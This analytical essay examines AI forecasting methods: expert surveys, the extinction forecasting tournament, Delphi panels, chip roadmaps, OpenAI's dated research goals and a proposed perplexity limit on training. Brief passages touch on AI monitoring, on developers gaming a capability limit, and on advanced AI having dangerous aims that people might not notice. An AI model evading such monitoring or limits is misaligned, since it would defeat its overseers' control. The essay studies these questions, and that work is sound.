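The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not agree this century. With that chance included, the probability of agreement reaches 50% at the 62.5th percentile (50/80) of the experts' distribution, which is halfway between the median and the upper quartile, at about 2057.

LEAP's experts answered two and a half years after AI Impacts' respondents, following rapid progress in AI, yet they gave a later date for an easier achievement. Their date may be later partly because a system counts only once it is on sale and most of a panel recognizes it. The mix of experts probably explains less, because Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts.

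LEAP also measures something that RAND's interquartile ranges could not show. Panelists give a 25th and a 75th percentile as well as a median, so the organizers can separate each expert's own uncertainty from the disagreement between experts:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' mean forecasts

In one question, experts forecast the share of American working hours that generative AI would assist in 2030. The median answer was 18%, but a quarter of the experts said 9% or less and a quarter said 30% or more. When Murphy and colleagues pooled all the experts' ranges, the standard deviation was 22 percentage points, and 53% of the variance came from individual experts' uncertainty. If all the ranges had had the same average, the standard deviation would still have been 16 points.

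### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts also asks when every occupation will be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents' dates for this are generations apart from their dates for the automation of every task. The two should be about the same, since an occupation is made up of tasks and AI Impacts tells respondents in both cases to consider what is feasible, not what employers will adopt.

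| Survey | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they point to two differences between the questionnaires. First, only the people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This could explain a 69-year gap only if the others thought a disruption very likely. Second, before answering the question, the people asked about occupations gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated and give a date for it.

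The second difference seems the more promising explanation. Someone who has just said that machines will not replace judges, for example, until 2150 can't consistently say that they will be able to do every job by 2050. The question about tasks doesn't prompt respondents to think of the hardest case, so they may read "every task" as "nearly every task." Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an earlier survey, found that attendees at three AI conferences expected machines to be able to automate 90% of human tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50, which suggests that the two readings could produce very different forecasts. AI Impacts could easily test the explanation by asking some people about the last task to be automated before asking about every task.

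Forecasts also depend heavily on whether respondents are asked for a year or a probability. Half the respondents named the year by which a milestone would have a given probability, and the other half gave its probability by given years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For machines that can do every task, the first group's even-chance date was 17 years away and the second group's was 34. AI Impacts combines the two, but its headline date would have been about 2040 using only the first group's answers and about 2057 using only the second's. That difference is larger than the 13 years by which the forecast moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The change between surveys is more trustworthy than either date because both surveys used the same wordings and the change was also statistically significant among respondents who named years.

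In 1963, RAND reworded its question about intelligent machines to describe an easier event, so the answers should have changed. AI Impacts' questions about tasks and occupations are so similar that the answers should hardly differ, yet asking about occupations instead of tasks lengthened the predicted wait from 24 years to 93. AI Impacts also provides cleaner evidence on the effect of wording, because it gave alternative versions to random groups in the same few weeks, whereas RAND had changed several things at once.

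### Why the tournament's two sides stayed apart

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the organizers hoped that discussion would combine specialists' knowledge with superforecasters' skill at prediction and lead the two groups to a shared estimate. But Karger (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, reported "minimal convergence," with the largest disagreement about AI. According to figures that Grace and colleagues cite, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%.

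On RAND's 1963–64 panels, by contrast, the final interquartile range was typically five-eighths as wide as the original. The comparison somewhat favors RAND, because its researchers dropped some questions on which early answers were far apart, while the tournament kept its most divisive one. RAND also measured the spread within a single panel, whereas the tournament's result concerns the gap between two groups, which could have remained even if the members of each group moved closer together. Still, estimates that begin very far apart can draw much closer together, as they did in RAND's early trial on atomic bombs.

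Incentives are one possible cause. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on accuracy comes too slowly for ordinary forecasting contests to work well on existential risk. Afterward, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggested in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when no result was likely to embarrass them soon. As support, they reported that people strongly worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. These people also overestimated how worried others were about the long run.

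This evidence fits the theory, but someone who sincerely expects the danger to arrive late would also give high long-run forecasts and ordinary short-run ones. Weak incentives can't be the whole explanation, since RAND's experts converged even though nobody scored their accuracy. Rewards for persuasion might have made matters worse by turning forecasters into advocates, but the tournament had no comparison group without such rewards.

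Another suggestion is that people in the tournament felt too little social pressure to conform. RAND's results count against this too, since its panels were anonymous and its control group converged without any feedback. Delphi still exerted a milder pressure, because only people with unusual answers had to justify them, and they could avoid doing so by moving toward the median. In the tournament, a person with an extreme forecast had colleagues who shared it.

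This makes the division into camps a better candidate. Each side had a respectable reason to discount the other, since the specialists knew the subject and the superforecasters had the record of accuracy. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with two small groups chosen because they disagreed. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eleven "skeptics," nine of them superforecasters, and eleven "concerned" participants. These groups also remained far apart, although people recruited for their strong disagreement may be unusually hard to persuade.

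But experts and superforecasters give similar answers to some questions about AI. In LEAP, which includes both groups, their dates for AGI are three years apart. Panelists also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, on which electricity is at level 8. Among those who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. This halved the gap without any organized debate, though both groups may have been responding to the same news. Even in the tournament, the two groups were fairly close on whether AGI would arrive. The superforecasters gave a 75% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm its existence by 2100, and the experts gave 85%, although only about 15 experts answered.

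The tournament's failure to converge therefore seems to have come mainly from the extinction question itself, with the division into camps making agreement harder. To estimate the chance of extinction, a forecaster must judge whether advanced AI will have dangerous aims, whether people will notice, and whether they can stop it. Neither side could settle these points with data in 2022. The atomic-bomb estimates probably depended more on facts and assumptions that the experts could compare. A proper test of the two methods would randomly assign similar people to a Delphi panel or a team debate and ask them all the same question. Until someone runs that test, the tournament's result is no evidence that Delphi would have done better, or that agreement would have brought the group closer to the truth.

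### Objections to expert panels

The choice of experts can determine a survey's result. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that only 29 of the 170 people who answered an earlier survey, by Müller and Bostrom, were among the most-cited AI researchers. The largest group, 72 people, had attended a conference on AGI, a goal that most AI researchers were not pursuing. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found the same problem in their 2018 survey, where people at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than people at two general conferences.

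AI Impacts has responded by recruiting from more publication venues. When it went from two venues to six, the newcomers' opinions were very similar to those of the original group. But in all three editions, respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia gave significantly earlier dates for machines that can do every task than those with degrees from North America did, so the regional mix of respondents still affects the forecast. LEAP looks for people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, which is sensible if the aim is to record influential opinion but doesn't select for accuracy.

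Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. LEAP's organizers hope to use short-range questions to learn whose long-range forecasts deserve more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate on the tournament questions with known answers, an early sign against either group's claim to authority.

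Most experts invited to recent AI surveys do not respond. The 2023 AI Impacts survey had a response rate of 15%. LEAP takes much more of participants' time, and about 7% of the roughly 4,000 people on its lists completed a survey. By comparison, Gordon and Helmer got answers from 82 of the roughly 150 experts they approached. If people who worry about AI are more willing to discuss it, the survey results will exaggerate the field's concern.

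Grace and colleagues reply that they paid respondents, revealed little about the subject in the invitation, and looked for bias but found no large one. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people, which suggests that enthusiasts did not dominate the sample. Murphy and colleagues did find an imbalance in LEAP's first survey. Of the experts who answered, 28% had ties to Effective Altruism, a philanthropic movement in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with 14% of those first invited. Staff of leading AI laboratories made up 18% of invitees but 8% of respondents.

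LEAP corrects for this by giving more weight to underrepresented groups until the panel resembles the invitation list in age, experience, affiliation and several other respects. The weighting barely changed the headline results. This suggests that imbalances in the characteristics the organizers measured had little effect, but weighting can't correct for differences they didn't measure. If the laboratory staff who joined think differently from those who declined, giving more weight to those who joined increases the error.

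The most damaging objection is that answers depend heavily on wording. In one experiment by the tournament's organizers, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly a factor of a million depending on how the question was asked. Estimates were far lower when people first saw the odds of other rare events. Grace and colleagues hope that technical training makes AI researchers less susceptible to framing, but they accept that large framing effects are evidence against the accuracy of any single answer.

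Precise wording can cause trouble of its own. LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid progress to 2030 and asked what percentage of its panelists would later choose each as the best match for what had happened. The answers for "rapid" averaged 23%, and the first version of the report presented this as the chance of rapid progress. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed why the two are different. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The right answer to LEAP's question is then

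0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 36%

At least one superforecaster admitted answering the wrong question, and others probably did too, because the scenarios ran to more than three pages. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* also criticized the scenarios. Respondents had only three to choose from, and even in the slow one, household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher by 2030, so anyone who expected less progress had no suitable option.

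The institute corrected the report but defended the question. People in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the panel's votes, so the organizers can score the forecasts and reward accuracy. They also trusted the panel's collective judgment more than any one member's. Murphy added that LEAP includes its own tests of framing. There is a good case for including some questions that can be scored, but titotal proposed a better remedy, which is to ask experts directly what they think will happen and then ask separately what the panel will say.

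### Which of Delphi's defects remain

LEAP addresses several faults that Gordon and Helmer found in their own study. It can compare the same individuals over time, although the number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first month and the second. It asks everyone for reasons, not just those with unusual answers. It gives forecasters detailed rules for deciding each outcome, which removes much of the ambiguity that troubled the 1964 respondents. Some ambiguity remains, and the organizers had to discard a question about AI in school lessons because so many people misunderstood it.

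Sackman's complaint that later Delphi rounds produce group suggestion does not apply to the AI Impacts surveys, because respondents never see one another's answers. But this also means that a respondent with a good argument has no way to share it. LEAP's panelists can read the published results before they answer a question again, so group suggestion may occur there, and it will be hard to detect. Gordon and Helmer thought two months between questionnaires was too long. LEAP waited nine months before repeating its question about AI's impact, and new AI models appeared in the meantime. That interval suits a study of how opinion responds to events, but researchers can't separate the effect of the events from the effect of seeing what others think.

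No one has found a way to check a forecast for 2050 in time to use it, either. LEAP's organizers can score their question about AGI by polling the panel, but they must wait until about 2050 to score a forecast for that year. Asking about the panel's opinion also affects the answers, because a forecaster who expects the panel to recognize AGI ten years late should give a date ten years after they expect AGI to arrive.

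## Roadmaps and forecasts that serve as plans

A roadmap is a dated plan of the performance targets a technology must reach and the obstacles to each. It comes from the people who intend to build the technology, whereas the experts on RAND's panels and in today's AI surveys forecast machines that others will have to build. Planners usually set the targets by extrapolating trends and then work backward to the research they need, so a roadmap combines an exploratory forecast with a normative one.

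Roadmaps came late to technological forecasting. Motorola, the electronics company, published an account of its roadmapping in 1987, near the end of the Cold War. American chipmakers drew up their first common roadmap in 1992, the year after the Soviet Union broke up. They were worried mainly about Japanese competitors, as was the Pentagon, because its weapons needed American chips.

### Motorola's roadmaps

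Willyard and McClees (1987) explain in *Motorola's Technology Roadmap Process* that the company wanted its business managers to pay proper attention to technology and to organize their forecasting. Some roadmaps followed a single emerging technology and compared Motorola's ability in it with that of competitors. Others covered a whole product line and had eight parts: a description of the business, a technology forecast, a matrix, a quality plan, an allocation of resources, a patent review, product descriptions and status reports, and a minority report. The matrix set technologies against years, so managers could see when each technology would be ready and which product would use it.

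Motorola's minority report let engineers argue for a technology that the main plan had passed over. The company kept this dissent in writing, so managers could return to it if the plan went wrong, whereas Delphi had encouraged dissenters to move toward the median.

When a forecast serves as a plan, an engineer who predicts that a component will be ready in three years may get the budget to develop it and the job of delivering it. This gives the engineer a reason to be careful, but also a reason to be optimistic, since a cautious date may lose the budget to another project.

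### How Moore's law became a schedule

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then at Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that the number of components on the most economical chip had roughly doubled every year since 1959. He had very little data but extrapolated the trend ten years ahead, to about 65,000 components. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years. Vanston and Vanston, in *Planning Tools for Informed Decisions*, give a rule of thumb that a trend can be extended for about half as long as it has lasted. By that rule, Moore could have extended his trend for three years.

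In an interview for a RAND project in the early 1980s, Moore told one of the Vanstons that for years he had been nervous about using his own law in business decisions. He knew how hard the past advances had been and doubted that the industry could keep them up. By the mid-1990s, according to press reports that Vanston and Vanston mention, Intel was basing its plans for a chip at the end of the century on the trend continuing.

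A chipmaker can't print narrower lines without new lithography machines, chemicals, masks and test equipment. These come from different suppliers, who each need years to develop them. A common target date helps them because a supplier has no customers if it is ready too early and loses them if it is late. In 1992 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose technology committee Moore chaired, brought together about 180 specialists from companies, universities and government to agree on what the industry would need over the next fifteen years. New editions of the roadmap followed in 1994 and 1997, and it became international in 1999.

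The roadmap's main targets were line widths. Each generation's target was about 0.7 times the previous width, which halves the area of a component (0.7² ≈ 0.49) and so doubles the number that fit on a chip. For each generation, working groups listed what lithography, wiring and testing would have to achieve. Later editions colored the entries to show whether a manufacturing solution existed, was known but unfinished, or was unknown. Engineers called a column full of unknowns the "red brick wall."

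| Line width (nanometers) | Production year in 1994 edition | In 1997 edition | In 1999 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2001 | 1999 | 1999 |
| 130 | 2004 | 2003 | 2002 |
| 100 | 2007 | 2006 | 2005 |
| 70 | 2010 | 2009 | 2008 |

The dates kept moving earlier because companies kept beating them. A chipmaker could assume its rivals would meet the published date, so it had to aim for an earlier one. Chips with 130-nanometer lines went into production in 2001, three years ahead of the schedule published in 1994. Moore said in the 1990s that his law had become more or less self-fulfilling, since everyone in the industry knew a company that did not follow the curve would fall behind.

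### Forecasts that change their own odds

RAND had met this problem thirty years earlier. Gordon and Helmer listed among the possible objections to their 1964 study that forecasts may fulfill or defeat themselves, and so be both undesirable and unreliable. Their analysis treats the forecast as one of the causes of the event. Let x be the probability that a forecaster announces, and f(x) the probability of the event once people have heard x and acted on it. A consistent forecast is one that remains correct after its own publication:

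f(x) = x

Such a value is called a fixed point. Suppose the event is the arrival of a new chipmaking machine by a certain date. The table shows three invented ways the industry might respond to a forecast.

| Announced chance | Mild encouragement: f(x) = 0.2 + 0.6x | Complacency: f(x) = 0.8 − 0.6x | Threshold: f(x) = 0.1 + 0.8(3x² − 2x³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 29% | 71% | 15% |
| 30% | 38% | 62% | 27% |
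| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 62% | 38% | 73% |
| 85% | 71% | 29% | 85% |

With mild encouragement, a more hopeful forecast persuades some suppliers to invest. If a forecaster announces 15%, the chance becomes 29%, so the forecast was too pessimistic. Announcing 29% would make it 37%, and further corrections lead to 50%, the only forecast that is still correct once announced. With complacency, a more hopeful forecast lowers the chance. If suppliers hear that the machine is 85% likely, they assume that somebody else is building it, and the chance falls to 29%. The only forecast that is still correct once announced is again 50%.

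The threshold case is closest to the semiconductor industry. Few suppliers invest unless they expect most of the others to do so, and forecasts of about 15%, 50% and 85% would each come true if announced. The middle forecast is unstable, since a small change in expectations moves the outcome further in the same direction. But a forecaster who always announces 15% and one who always announces 85% would both be well calibrated. It would be impossible to tell from their records which of them understood the technology better, because each forecast would have helped to bring about the outcome.

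A consistent forecast always exists if f changes smoothly, because a curve running from the left side of the chart to the right, between 0 and 1, has to meet the diagonal somewhere. Herbert Simon applied this reasoning to election forecasts in 1954, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani applied it to economic forecasts the same year. If f jumps, there may be no consistent forecast. Suppose a government acts to prevent a kind of accident only when forecasters put the chance above 30%. If the chance is 60% without government action and 10% with it, any forecast up to 30% is too low and any higher forecast is too high. A warning above 30% can therefore be useful, because it prompts the government to act, even though it is wrong as a prediction.

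In practice, nobody knows f. Gordon and Helmer replied that the objection applies even more to less systematic forecasts. That is a fair defense of asking a panel, but it doesn't help anyone interpret a forecast that came true.

### OpenAI's dated goals

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave dates for automating the company's own research. Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026) reports that he called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He also described these objectives as the core of OpenAI's research program, which made them a plan as well as an exploratory forecast.

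On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal by its own measurements. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It keeps March 2028 as the date for the automated researcher.

Whether OpenAI really met the goal depends on how often an intern has to succeed, and the definition sets no success rate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in November, OpenAI said its agents completed without human help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of a trained model. A system with these results can do some of an intern's work, including some long tasks, but a supervisor could not rely on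 it to finish a morning's work. OpenAI met the goal as it defined it. A company that sets, defines and grades its own target has a lot of room to succeed, and OpenAI will have the same room in March 2028 unless it publishes a test beforehand.

### Epoch AI's list of obstacles

OpenAI has not published a list of the obstacles to meeting its dates. The closest thing to such a list is Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), which examines whether the compute used in the largest training runs could keep growing about fourfold a year until the end of the decade. For each of four constraints, Epoch estimated the largest training run that would be feasible in 2030.

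| Constraint | Largest feasible run in 2030, relative to GPT-4 | Reason for the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 10,000 times | Utilities need years to add generation and transmission |
| Chips | 50,000 times | Factories lack capacity for advanced packaging and fast memory |
| Data | 80,000 times | Developers may run short of text, images and video |
| Latency | 1,000,000 times | Each training step must wait for signals to cross the system |

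The lowest limit determines how large a run can be, so Epoch concluded that a run of about 2 × 10^29 operations would probably be feasible by 2030. That is roughly in line with the fourfold trend. The ranges were wide, and the power limit alone allowed anything from a tenth of that figure to ten times as much.

Epoch's table resembles a page of the semiconductor roadmap, with a target, a date and an obstacle in each row. But Epoch could not assign anyone to remove the obstacles. Epoch also asked what developers could do, but left open whether they would want to spend hundreds of billions of dollars to do it.

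Later evidence supports the feasibility estimate better than the trend. By late 2025 Epoch's survey of construction sites showed several data centers on course to draw a gigawatt or more during 2026, in line with the growth in power it had assumed. Growth of fourfold a year from GPT-4, which used about 2 × 10^25 operations, would have brought the largest runs to about 3 × 10^27 by late 2026. Yet most of Anthropic's 2026 models, including some at the frontier, used less than a thirtieth of that, according to the figures Kaplan released in December. None of Epoch's four constraints explains the gap. Anthropic evidently found better uses for its chips than a single enormous training run, a possibility that Epoch's list of physical obstacles didn't cover.

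Data-center contracts commit companies to the scaling they expect. In the broadcast announcing the research goals, Altman also said that OpenAI had committed to about 30 gigawatts of computing capacity, at a cost of about $1.4 trillion over several years. That much capacity is needed only if AI keeps improving and attracting customers. Once the data centers are built, their owners have a strong incentive to use them, so the forecast helps bring about the growth in compute it was based on. The size of training runs is less certain, because owners can also use the chips to answer customers' questions or run thousands of small experiments.

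### The proposal to limit perplexity

Late in 2026 OpenAI proposed using a capability measure to slow AI down. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested perplexity, which is another way of expressing pretraining loss:

perplexity = e^loss

At a loss of 0.90, a model's average uncertainty about the next token (a word or piece of a word) is equivalent to a choice among about 2.5 equally likely options, and at 0.69 to a choice between two. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage, in which Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expected new transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he did not know which ones. He wanted developers to agree on a first limit and not to cross it until their ability to monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. One possible milestone was a successor to today's practice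 of reading a model's written reasoning.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that limits on AI's ability relative to people should loosen as safety methods improve, and that a developer should have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers observed it, or what would happen to a developer that did not.

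Kaplan replied for Anthropic on December 4. He welcomed shared measures but warned that loss leaves out much of what makes models capable, that developers could game it, and that a limit would push them toward more reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports another point from his reply, that a laboratory waiting at the limit could use the time to find better ways to train.

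OpenAI's history supports the first of these warnings. If developers had agreed in 2024 not to build models with a loss below 0.90, the agreement would have allowed o3 but forbidden GPT-4.5, although o3 was the more capable model.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example of gaming a perplexity limit. A model that can never produce the letter Z assigns zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity on that text is infinite, but it may still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick but might miss subtler ones. Some changes, such as training a model to predict several tokens at once, would be hard to classify as gaming or not.

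Even honest developers would have trouble comparing results. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. If two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 90, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.60. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, provided both companies used the same text. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily supply a common test set.

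They support the proposal despite its faults, because a weak limit would still slow development and could be improved. They worry more that companies would accumulate better algorithms without using them. If someone then lifted or broke the limit, capabilities could jump back to near their old trend.

It is also uncertain how far away the limit is. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward. A fall from 0.90, roughly OpenAI's level in 2025, to 0.70 would take nine years at the old rate and fifteen months at the new one. The change may be partly an artifact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks this unlikely, but reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects it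 and that OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text.

### Where the comparison with chip roadmaps fails

| | Semiconductor roadmap | OpenAI's research goals | Proposed perplexity limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Line width | Research intern, then researcher | A loss not yet specified |
| When it applies | Stated year | September 2026 and March 2028 | Until monitoring improves |
| Listed obstacles | Entries with no known solution | None in public | Missing ways to monitor AI |
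| Author | Industry association | One company | No agreed body |
| Check on results | Anyone can buy and examine a chip | OpenAI's own measurements | No agreed checker |

A roadmap and a pacing agreement are similar as documents. Both need a common measure, a series of thresholds and a list of unsolved problems. Pachocki's missing monitoring method would have appeared in red on a semiconductor roadmap chart.

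A roadmap and a pacing agreement differ in what each company gains by going along. A chipmaker wanted to reach the next line width, and it was better off if its suppliers and their other customers were working to the same date, so the roadmap could run on published dates without anyone enforcing it. A pacing agreement would need somebody to enforce it, because each company would gain by crossing the limit while the others held back. OpenAI paused some of its own work in September 2026 and said it did so "at a real competitive cost," according to Constantin.

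Secrecy makes enforcement harder. Rival chipmakers also kept their production methods secret, but a competitor could cut open a finished chip and measure the lines. Outsiders can't measure the loss of an unreleased model. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's figures helped its competitors, and Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting evidence from METR's report on its research. As a partial remedy, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has since proposed publishing how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organizations access to its internal systems.

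No AI body yet has the standing the Semiconductor Industry Association had. In September 2026 six AI companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight, but Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its terms as "police yourselves." Altman has linked the perplexity proposal to the accord's promise of common standards, so the accord may be a place to start. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, argues that a more basic problem is that supporters of pacing have not settled what it would mean in practice.

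AI companies coordinate with their suppliers somewhat as the chipmakers did. They buy chips from a few designers, who depend on a few factories and memory makers, and all of them plan years ahead, expecting demand to grow. The suppliers learn about expected demand through contracts and orders, but they have no shared document that lists what might go wrong.

### Whether investment confirms the trend

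Moore's law, which people often cite as proof that long extrapolations work, held for about half a century because the industry kept spending more on research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Anyone who forecast chip density in 1975 was also forecasting, usually without saying so, that companies would pay for the extra researchers.

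A trend of this kind still counts as evidence, because spending doesn't guarantee that a target will be met. The 2001 edition of the semiconductor roadmap projected that processors would run at more than 11 gigahertz by 2010. Desktop processors that year ran at between 3 and 4 gigahertz, because faster ones got too hot. The same companies had pursued narrower lines and higher speeds with the same budgets, but they largely met the line-width target and fell far short of the speed target. The long record for line width therefore shows that spending could still produce progress there.

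The record supports the forecast that progress will continue if spending keeps growing as it has, but it gives no independent support to the assumption that spending will keep growing. In AI, these two claims are easy to confuse. Investors pay for data centers because the trend points to more capable models, and forecasters extend the trend because data centers are being built. Treating the investment and the forecast as separate evidence counts the same belief twice.

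Some of the evidence does not depend on the forecasts. A half-built data center is evidence about the supply of compute in 2028, whatever its owner's reasons for building it. Revenue from customers is better evidence still, since most of them are paying for what a model can do today. Further ahead, the forecasts depend mostly on spending continuing to grow. Anthropic's computing bill was running at about $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026 and growing fourfold annually. Four more years at that rate would bring it to $10 trillion, around a third of American national output, so spending growth will have to slow before then even if technical progress does not. AI forecasters could follow Novick and Pardee's advice and draw a second line for flat spending next to the usual one.

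## What AI forecasters cite from the older field

AI forecasters' reference lists suggest that few of them have come across Novick and Pardee's advice. The many resemblances between the two fields could mean that AI forecasters rediscovered the older methods. Reference lists are good evidence of whether they cited the older work, but much weaker evidence of whether they rediscovered it.

### Nine works and their references

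The table covers nine influential works published between 2020 and 2025. They were checked for references to eight older forecasters and to any article from the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. Six of the forecasters, Lenz, Ayres, Jantsch, Martino, Helmer and Dalkey, appear in earlier sections. The other two are Harold Linstone, who co-edited a standard 1975 book on Delphi, and William Ascher, a political scientist who studied the accuracy of old forecasts.

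The earliest of the nine is *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which showed how a model's pretraining loss falls as developers add parameters, data and compute. The second with a complete list is *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), a study of training compute.

| Work | Part checked | Any of the eight forecasters | Articles from the journal | Oldest dated source |
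|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, scaling laws | Full list | None | None | 1994 |
| Sevilla and colleagues, training compute | Full list | None | None | 1958 |
| Kwa and colleagues, time horizon (revised version) | Full list | None | None | 2001 |
| Ho and colleagues, capability scale | Full list | None | None | 2016 |
| Grace and colleagues, survey (2025 journal version) | Opening sections | None there | Two | 1981 |
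| Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors | Not checked | – | – | – |
| Report on the persuasion tournament | Not checked | – | – | – |
| First report of the LEAP panel | Not checked | – | – | – |
| *AI 2027* | Not checked | – | – | – |

None of the four complete lists includes any of the eight forecasters or any article from the journal. A search by surname alone would have given a false match, because Sevilla and colleagues list a Lenz who has no connection to Wright Field and co-wrote a paper on the language models of AI21, an Israeli company.

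The same list shows that the researchers read old publications for data on early AI systems, including Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 paper on the perceptron, an early neural network. But their only older source on technological trends is Gordon Moore's 1965 article. Their account of previous research on compute trends starts in 2018 with Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI, who found that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months. Kwa and colleagues begin their account of quantitative AI forecasting with the same study.

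The survey by Grace and colleagues is a partial exception. Its list of earlier surveys of AI experts begins with one from 2009, 45 years after Gordon and Helmer published their report. But two of those surveys, by Baum and colleagues and by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, appeared in the older field's main journal, *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*. Grace and colleagues cited them for recent opinions about AI, not for their methods.

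The absence of the eight names means less for some works than for others. Kaplan and colleagues predicted performance from the resources used in training, not from the date, so Lenz's charts were never an obvious source. The closest older work is on learning curves. In 1936 Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, reported that the labor needed to build an airplane fell by about 20% each time cumulative production doubled. The formula for model size in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* has the same mathematical form:

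L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant. Doubling N reduces the loss by about 5%. Wright isn't in the reference list either, but he isn't one of the eight names checked, so the check would have missed him if he had been listed.

The four lists are also not independent tests. Anson Ho co-wrote both the compute study and the capability scale. Sevilla and colleagues cite Kaplan and colleagues, Kwa and colleagues cite Sevilla and Cotra, and Ho and colleagues cite METR and the research behind *AI 2027*. In the preprint of their survey, Grace and colleagues thank Cotra, Sevilla and Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked its panel to predict METR's time horizon. If one member of a community this close had never heard of Lenz, the others would be less likely to have heard of him.

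### Authors who cite both fields

Some people who write about AI forecasting know the older field well. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who used Delphi in 2020 to set a research agenda for AI forecasting, cite two works by Helmer and drew on Linstone's book when designing their questionnaire. They call trend extrapolation the most widely used statistical technique in forecasting. One of them, David Manheim, earned a doctorate at RAND's graduate school, which is named after Frederick Pardee, co-author of the 1969 guidelines on performance measures.

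They also noticed that the two fields had little to do with each other. *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* had published few broad studies of AI's future. They suggested that AI might be harder to model than other technologies because it is difficult to measure and many of its branches could independently transform the economy. They recommended a full review of forecasting methods for people working on AI.

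Luke Muehlhauser had already reviewed part of this history for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker. In 2016 he reviewed past forecasts about AI, and in 2019 he examined what could be learned from old long-range forecasting exercises in general. Open Philanthropy employed Cotra when she wrote her 2020 report and funded Sevilla's work on compute. These ties don't show that either of them used Muehlhauser's reviews, but they could have learned about the older field through Open Philanthropy.

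Lafond, who specializes in forecasting technology costs, cites both Ayres and the AI Impacts survey in his chapter. His bibliography also includes seven articles from *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* and two 2024 papers on how well language models forecast. But the chapter is little evidence of what AI forecasters read, because Lafond's research belongs to the older field.

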